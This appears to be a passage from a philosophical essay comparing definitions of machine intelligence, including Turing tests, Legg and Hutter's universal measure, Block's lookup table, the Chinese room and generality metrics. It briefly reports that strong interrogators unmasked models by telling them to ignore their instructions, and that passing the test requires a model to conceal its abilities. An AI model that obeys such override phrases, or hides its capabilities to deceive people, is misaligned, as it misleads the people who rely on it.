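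The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test without changing its parameters. Without it, the model did not do significantly better than ELIZA, although it could solve many problems that ELIZA could not. The interrogators seem to have judged manner more than ability. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some correctly identified the human because she didn't know something that any AI should know, so a model has to hide much of what it can do to pass. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

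A tougher interrogator might get different results. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, though few tried this and they may simply have been better judges. Rapaport doubts that there is a single Turing test, and would rather ask whether a system consistently passes many such tests with many judges. But even that would not settle much, since a machine that was identified because it knew too much chemistry would be no less intelligent.

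### Breadth and depth

Chen and colleagues keep Turing's idea that behaviour is evidence of intelligence, but they look at far more than conversation. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. This requires both breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within them). A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic but has no breadth.

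According to the extracts on Daily Nous, they argue that we infer other people's understanding from what those people say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and that we should treat machines the same way. This is an inference to the best explanation. If one system can write a poem, debug a program and prove a theorem, general intelligence would explain all three, whereas a separate trick for each would be a strange coincidence. Their three levels of evidence are meant to make that coincidence progressively harder to believe. In February 2026 they placed models at the second level, expert work. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which independent computer checks confirmed. The proof arguably belongs at the third level, revolutionary discovery, although Alpöge steered the search.

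They also answer several objections, the first being that models are "stochastic parrots". In the version Johnson reports, this charge implies that models must fail on truly new problems, a prediction that the mathematics of 2026 has refuted. A critic can withdraw the prediction and still claim that models don't understand, but then has to say what understanding adds.

Another objection is that intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. On Daily Nous, Will Conner responds that Hawking did have a body, and that the serious version of the objection is about learning from feedback from the environment. This seems right, since Hawking's case shows that someone can keep his intelligence with very little movement,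 but not that he could have acquired it that way. However, models now get plenty of feedback from programs they run and games they play, so the serious version no longer clearly excludes them.

Daniel Story, in the same discussion, finds a tension in the reply. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, and people can control their limbs, so they can hardly call a demand for motor control "anthropocentric bias". They could point to the word "almost" in their definition, but then they need a principle for deciding which human abilities a machine may lack.

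The objection about agency is that models don't form goals of their own. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered accurately, even if it spoke only when asked. Conner thinks general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly. Models are better at working out what to aim for within a task than at starting one unprompted. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra had to find out what counted as winning and then planned how to win, but it would not have started playing unless someone had asked it to. We would probably call a person who never did anything unprompted passive rather than stupid.

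The most direct disagreement is over how many things a system can be bad at and still count as generally intelligent. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, argues that we don't, because models were still worse than almost everyone at some tasks. His examples, from early 2026, include organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom and running a vending machine while someone tries to scam it. Several of them concern long projects, where models have since improved a good deal. Todd also sets a higher standard than Chen and colleagues. They compare a model with an individual person, who is also bad at most things, whereas he compares it with people skilled at each job, arguing that nobody hires a person picked at random.

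Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares current models to the ENIAC of 1945, which was slow and unreliable but was still a general-purpose computer because it could be programmed to do many different things. Current models are clearly general in that sense. Todd calls them "impressively general" but reserves "AGI" for a system without their gaps in ability. *A Definition of AGI*, which lists ten separate abilities, supports his stricter use of the term.

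### Success across environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that didn't use people as the standard. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared definitions by psychologists and concluded that most of them describe an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and it keeps the coins if it is right. The best policy with fair coins is to always guess one head, but if the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of past results will do better.

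V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum covers every environment that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The result, Υ (a capital upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

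Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are only three environments.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Reward for a chess specialist | Reward for a simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores about 0.017 and the learner about 0.119, seven times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be less intelligent in their sense than even a program that just keeps a table of which actions worked, because that program could pick up simple regularities almost anywhere.

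No program can compute K. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes a practical test hard to build. But a definition can be good even if it relies on something that can't be computed. Mathematicians have a good definition of randomness, for example, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern.

The choice of reference machine, in effect the programming language used to measure K, is a more serious problem. In a language with a short command for chess, chess might take 3 bits and the guessing game 10. This swaps their weights, so the specialist scores 0.128 and the learner 0.032, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable languages. But a difference of only 7 bits changes a weight by a factor of 128, and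 they would still need to justify which languages count as reasonable.

The weights also depend on Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this reason for the weights, because an agent could score well by mastering very simple environments that nobody will ever be in. Legg and Hutter accept that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. If so, the formula doesn't measure what most people mean by intelligence.

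Nobody can say what a current model would score. The ARC-AGI-3 games are a small, practical sample of unfamiliar environments with unstated goals. The best models now finish nearly all of them, but the designers chose those games to suit people.

Some critics think no machine could do well in the environments that matter. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, because people and their surroundings are complex systems that no computable model can capture. They stress that real environments are "non-ergodic", which roughly means that past long-run averages need not predict the future. This makes learning by induction difficult. But people live in the same environments and have no exact model of them either. To show that machines can't cope, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that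 people cope by some means no machine could use. Rapaport notes that their earlier arguments to this effect have not won general agreement.

### Block's lookup table

Legg and Hutter place no limits on what goes on inside the agent, and neither does Turing. The philosopher Ned Block thinks this is a mistake, and in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* he defends "psychologism", the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

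The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in both blog discussions of the article by Chen and colleagues, argues against them with the example of a machine that contains a huge list. Suppose Turing's game lasts an hour. The programmers write down every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's side sounds sensible. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and sends the next line. It would pass the test, yet it does no more thinking than someone looking up a number in a phone book. Maudlin says that if anyone involved is intelligent, it is the people who programmed the list.

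*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls memorisation the best argument against such tests. But the table has to be extraordinarily large. Consider one that lists a reply for every possible input of 100 tokens, which is about 75 words, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of entries is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Most possible inputs to a language model are gibberish, but the sensible ones still outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, of which there are roughly 10⁸⁰. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point in a 100-token input, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ such inputs, and current models accept inputs thousands of times as long.

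A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, stores about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. That is too few to hold a separate entry for every possible input, and training can include only a tiny fraction of those inputs. The same parameters have to serve for enormous numbers of different inputs, so if the model answers most of them well, it must be generalising. This weakens Block's objection in practice, because a lookup table can't explain how a real machine succeeds.

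The impossibility of building Block's machine does not weaken his objection in principle, because his claim is about what intelligence is, and an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. Maudlin makes this point and adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. We are confident that Block's table doesn't think because we know it only retrieves stored answers. A language model is too small to work that way, so it must do something else.

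*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes even the point of principle, arguing that the table's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. A table for hour-long conversations does behave differently from a person, since it has no replies after the first hour. But Block could make the table long enough for a whole human life, and most people would still feel that it was only looking things up.

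Ruling out the table leaves many less extreme possibilities. For example, a model can generalise through a patchwork of shortcuts that fails when the rules change, as GPT-4 often did in base 9. Maudlin thinks we should call something intelligent only if we have good reason to think it works in a way appropriately similar to how we do. He compares this to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing fakes.

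This is good advice about evidence but less helpful as a definition. As Maudlin admits, we don't understand how people do it, so nobody can say which similarities matter. Researchers can at least find out whether a model carries out a general procedure on a given task, though the answer will differ from task to task. Induction heads carry out one such procedure.

### Meaning and understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for manipulating the symbols and passes back answers that a native speaker might have written. Searle concluded that neither the man nor the whole arrangement understands Chinese, because the rules concern only the shapes of the symbols (their syntax) and not what they mean (their semantics). The best-known reply is that the system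 as a whole understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that both sides of the Chinese room debate dispute who understands without saying what understanding is. It locates the intelligence in the rulebook, which came from its author's understanding. This is plausible for rules that a person wrote, but a language model's equivalent of the rulebook is billions of parameters produced by training. No author wrote those parameters from an understanding of Chinese, although millions of people wrote the training text.

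Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, applies Searle's distinction to Chen and colleagues. He first objects that their definition is circular if "cognitive tasks" just means tasks that need intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because a definition based on performance can't tell intelligence from a good imitation, just as a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to rule out pyrite. He would define intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

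The miner can go on to weigh his find or test it with acid. It's much less clear how to test a model further, since its written reasoning looks exactly like what Feser describes. Feser answers that we don't need another test. We know that a stage magician isn't doing real magic, however good the trick, because we know what kind of methods he uses. In the same way, Feser says, we know that algorithms respond only to the physical properties of symbols, so more data and better algorithms will just make the simulation more convincing.

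But neurons also respond only to physical properties, such as voltages and chemical concentrations. If that prevents a network from grasping meaning, it should also prevent a brain from doing so, unless there is more to the mind than the brain. This argument may not trouble Feser, who wrote a book on human nature called *Immortal Souls*, but it should trouble the many critics who say models merely shuffle symbols and also think people are entirely physical.

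The argument also depends heavily on the word "simulation". A simulated fire doesn't burn anything, but a simulated addition gives the real sum. A perfect simulation of intelligence would therefore lack intelligence if intelligence is like fire, but would have it if intelligence is like addition. Feser is consistent, since he sides with critics who deny that even a calculator shows intelligence. One reader of his blog asks whether, on his view, there is anything a computer will never be able to *do*. If there isn't, no future achievement could count against his view, and his dispute with Chen and colleagues is not about what the machines can do.

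The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities that work without anyone understanding them. Termites build well-ventilated mounds without knowing any engineering, and an adding machine doesn't know what numbers are. People often use the phrase to criticize language models, but Dennett thought that comprehension is built from competences and comes in degrees. A child who can only recite the formula for the area of a triangle understands very little. If she can also apply it to an odd shape, spot someone else's mistake and explain why the formula includes a half, it is hard to say what else understanding would require.

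Judged this way, models understand some things well and others patchily. They came close to mastering the earlier puzzle about weights on balanced scales when it was given in words, but not when it was given in pictures. According to a reply on Leiter Reports, law professors have found that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. This is apparently because the models learn from written decisions and so miss the reasons that judges leave out, a serious gap that law students share.

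### Two black boxes

*Nature* later published *AI and the human mind*, a short reply to Chen and colleagues by Vannacci (2026). Vannacci says they treat people and language models as comparable black boxes, to be judged by their outputs, when only the human mind is one. We don't fully know how human minds work, and our concept of intelligence came from them. Engineers built the models, and we know that they work by statistically optimising token prediction. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain their behaviour without appealing to intelligence. On this view, establishing that a machine is intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

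The asymmetry is real, and it supports Maudlin's advice to take a machine's construction into account. But no machine could meet Vannacci's condition, because a machine's mechanism always explains what it does. The condition also implies, oddly, that if neuroscientists worked out the whole mechanism of the brain, we would no longer need to call anyone intelligent, because we would have a sufficient explanation of human behaviour.

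More than one explanation of a model's behaviour can be true. "It minimised its prediction error" explains how a model came to have its parameters, and "it carries the one" may explain how those parameters produce the right sum. Engineers understand the first kind of explanation well, but only parts of the second. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors Vannacci criticises, says in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful".

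### "It only learned statistics"

A more common argument is that a model isn't intelligent because it only learned statistics. This argument predates language models; according to *The New Associationism* (2026), critics of neural networks often made it in the late twentieth century.

As it stands, the argument that a machine isn't intelligent because it learned only statistics commits the genetic fallacy, since it judges the machine by its origins instead of by what it is now. If a woman learned all her Italian from opera, her vocabulary may be skewed toward operatic subjects, but we would find out whether she speaks Italian by talking to her. The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that nothing can become intelligent by learning only statistics, but that is what the critic was supposed to prove. This premise is also hard to state without excluding people. *The New Associationism*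 notes that many theories of learning are statistical in some sense, including theories on which people weigh rich hypotheses against the evidence.

One better way to use the same facts is as evidence. If the woman sings an aria perfectly, she may have learned it by sound, so knowing about her education is a reason to ask her something that isn't in the libretto. Similarly, training on text often produces shortcuts, so it is reasonable to test a model on altered or unfamiliar tasks before crediting it with a general ability. But a good enough performance on those tasks can outweigh the suspicion that the model is relying on shortcuts.

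The second is to adopt a definition of intelligence on which a system's training history matters. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, so the amount of training is part of what we are measuring. Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. This is true, but it concerns skill rather than the efficiency of acquiring it. Someone who uses Chollet's definition therefore commits no fallacy by citing the trillions of tokens used to train a model.

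### Doing without the word

Dhar and colleagues would rather measure generality than argue about intelligence. They separate three assumptions that people tend to treat as one: that we want systems that do well on many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent them all, and that a real inner trait called intelligence explains the results. They keep only the first. They imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot for all three sports, another for just the first two, and the third for an underlying "athletic intelligence". Only the first engineer's robot plays all three well. However, the third robot fails because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that no single trait could serve all three sports, so the example doesn't show that no such trait exists.

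They also argue that an average score isn't enough, since one model may fail on the hardest tasks and another on trivial ones. They therefore look at a model's success rate ψ(h) at each level of difficulty h. With h̄ as the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, they define

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, and generality = 1/S

This works for models of similar ability. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond gets 0.31, while one that solves a random half of the tasks up to difficulty 10 gets 0.15 because it is less predictable. But a model that solves every task up to difficulty 10 gets only 0.11, so the most capable of the three counts as the least general. Reporting which tasks a model can do, and how reliably, would avoid this problem and most of the philosophical questions, though it would not satisfy someone who wants to know whether the model understands anything.

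In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", and says the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat it as a single thing. AI may be intelligent in one sense and not in another. Magnus also objects to sliding from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use to mean superintelligence and that brings to mind robots from films.

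When we ask whether an AI system is intelligent, we could mean GPT-5, one conversation with GPT-5, or all the electrical activity in the data centre, as a commenter on Leiter Reports points out. We can ask about any of these as long as we say which, so the commenter seems to go too far in rejecting the whole idea because of this ambiguity. But the choice can change the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games in one harness and very well in another, so a verdict on the parameters alone could differ from a verdict on the whole system.

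| Sense of "intelligent" | What it requires | Main difficulty | Current systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing for a person (Turing) | Interrogators can't tell it from a human | Rewards a humanlike manner | Pass short tests when given a persona |
| Breadth and depth (Chen and colleagues) | Strong performance in most cognitive fields | No agreement on which gaps matter | Yes compared with an individual; not yet compared with skilled people at nearly everything |
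| Success across environments (Legg and Hutter) | High reward in many environments, with simple ones counting most | Nobody can compute it, and rankings depend on the reference machine | No score possible, but far broader than a chess computer |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | New skills from little prior knowledge and experience | Relevant training is hard to measure | Learn new games in few moves, after enormous training |
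| The right inner process (Block) | Suitable processing behind the behaviour | Nobody knows which processes qualify | Not lookup tables; general procedures on some tasks, shortcuts on others |
| Understanding as ability (Dennett) | Enough connected competences | No sharp threshold | Good in some subjects, patchy in others |
| Understanding as more than ability (Searle, Feser) | A grasp of meaning that symbol processing can't supply | No performance could confirm or refute it | No, by the nature of the method |
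| Generality (Dhar and colleagues) | Reliable success over a wide range of tasks | Depends on the choice of tasks | High, but uneven |
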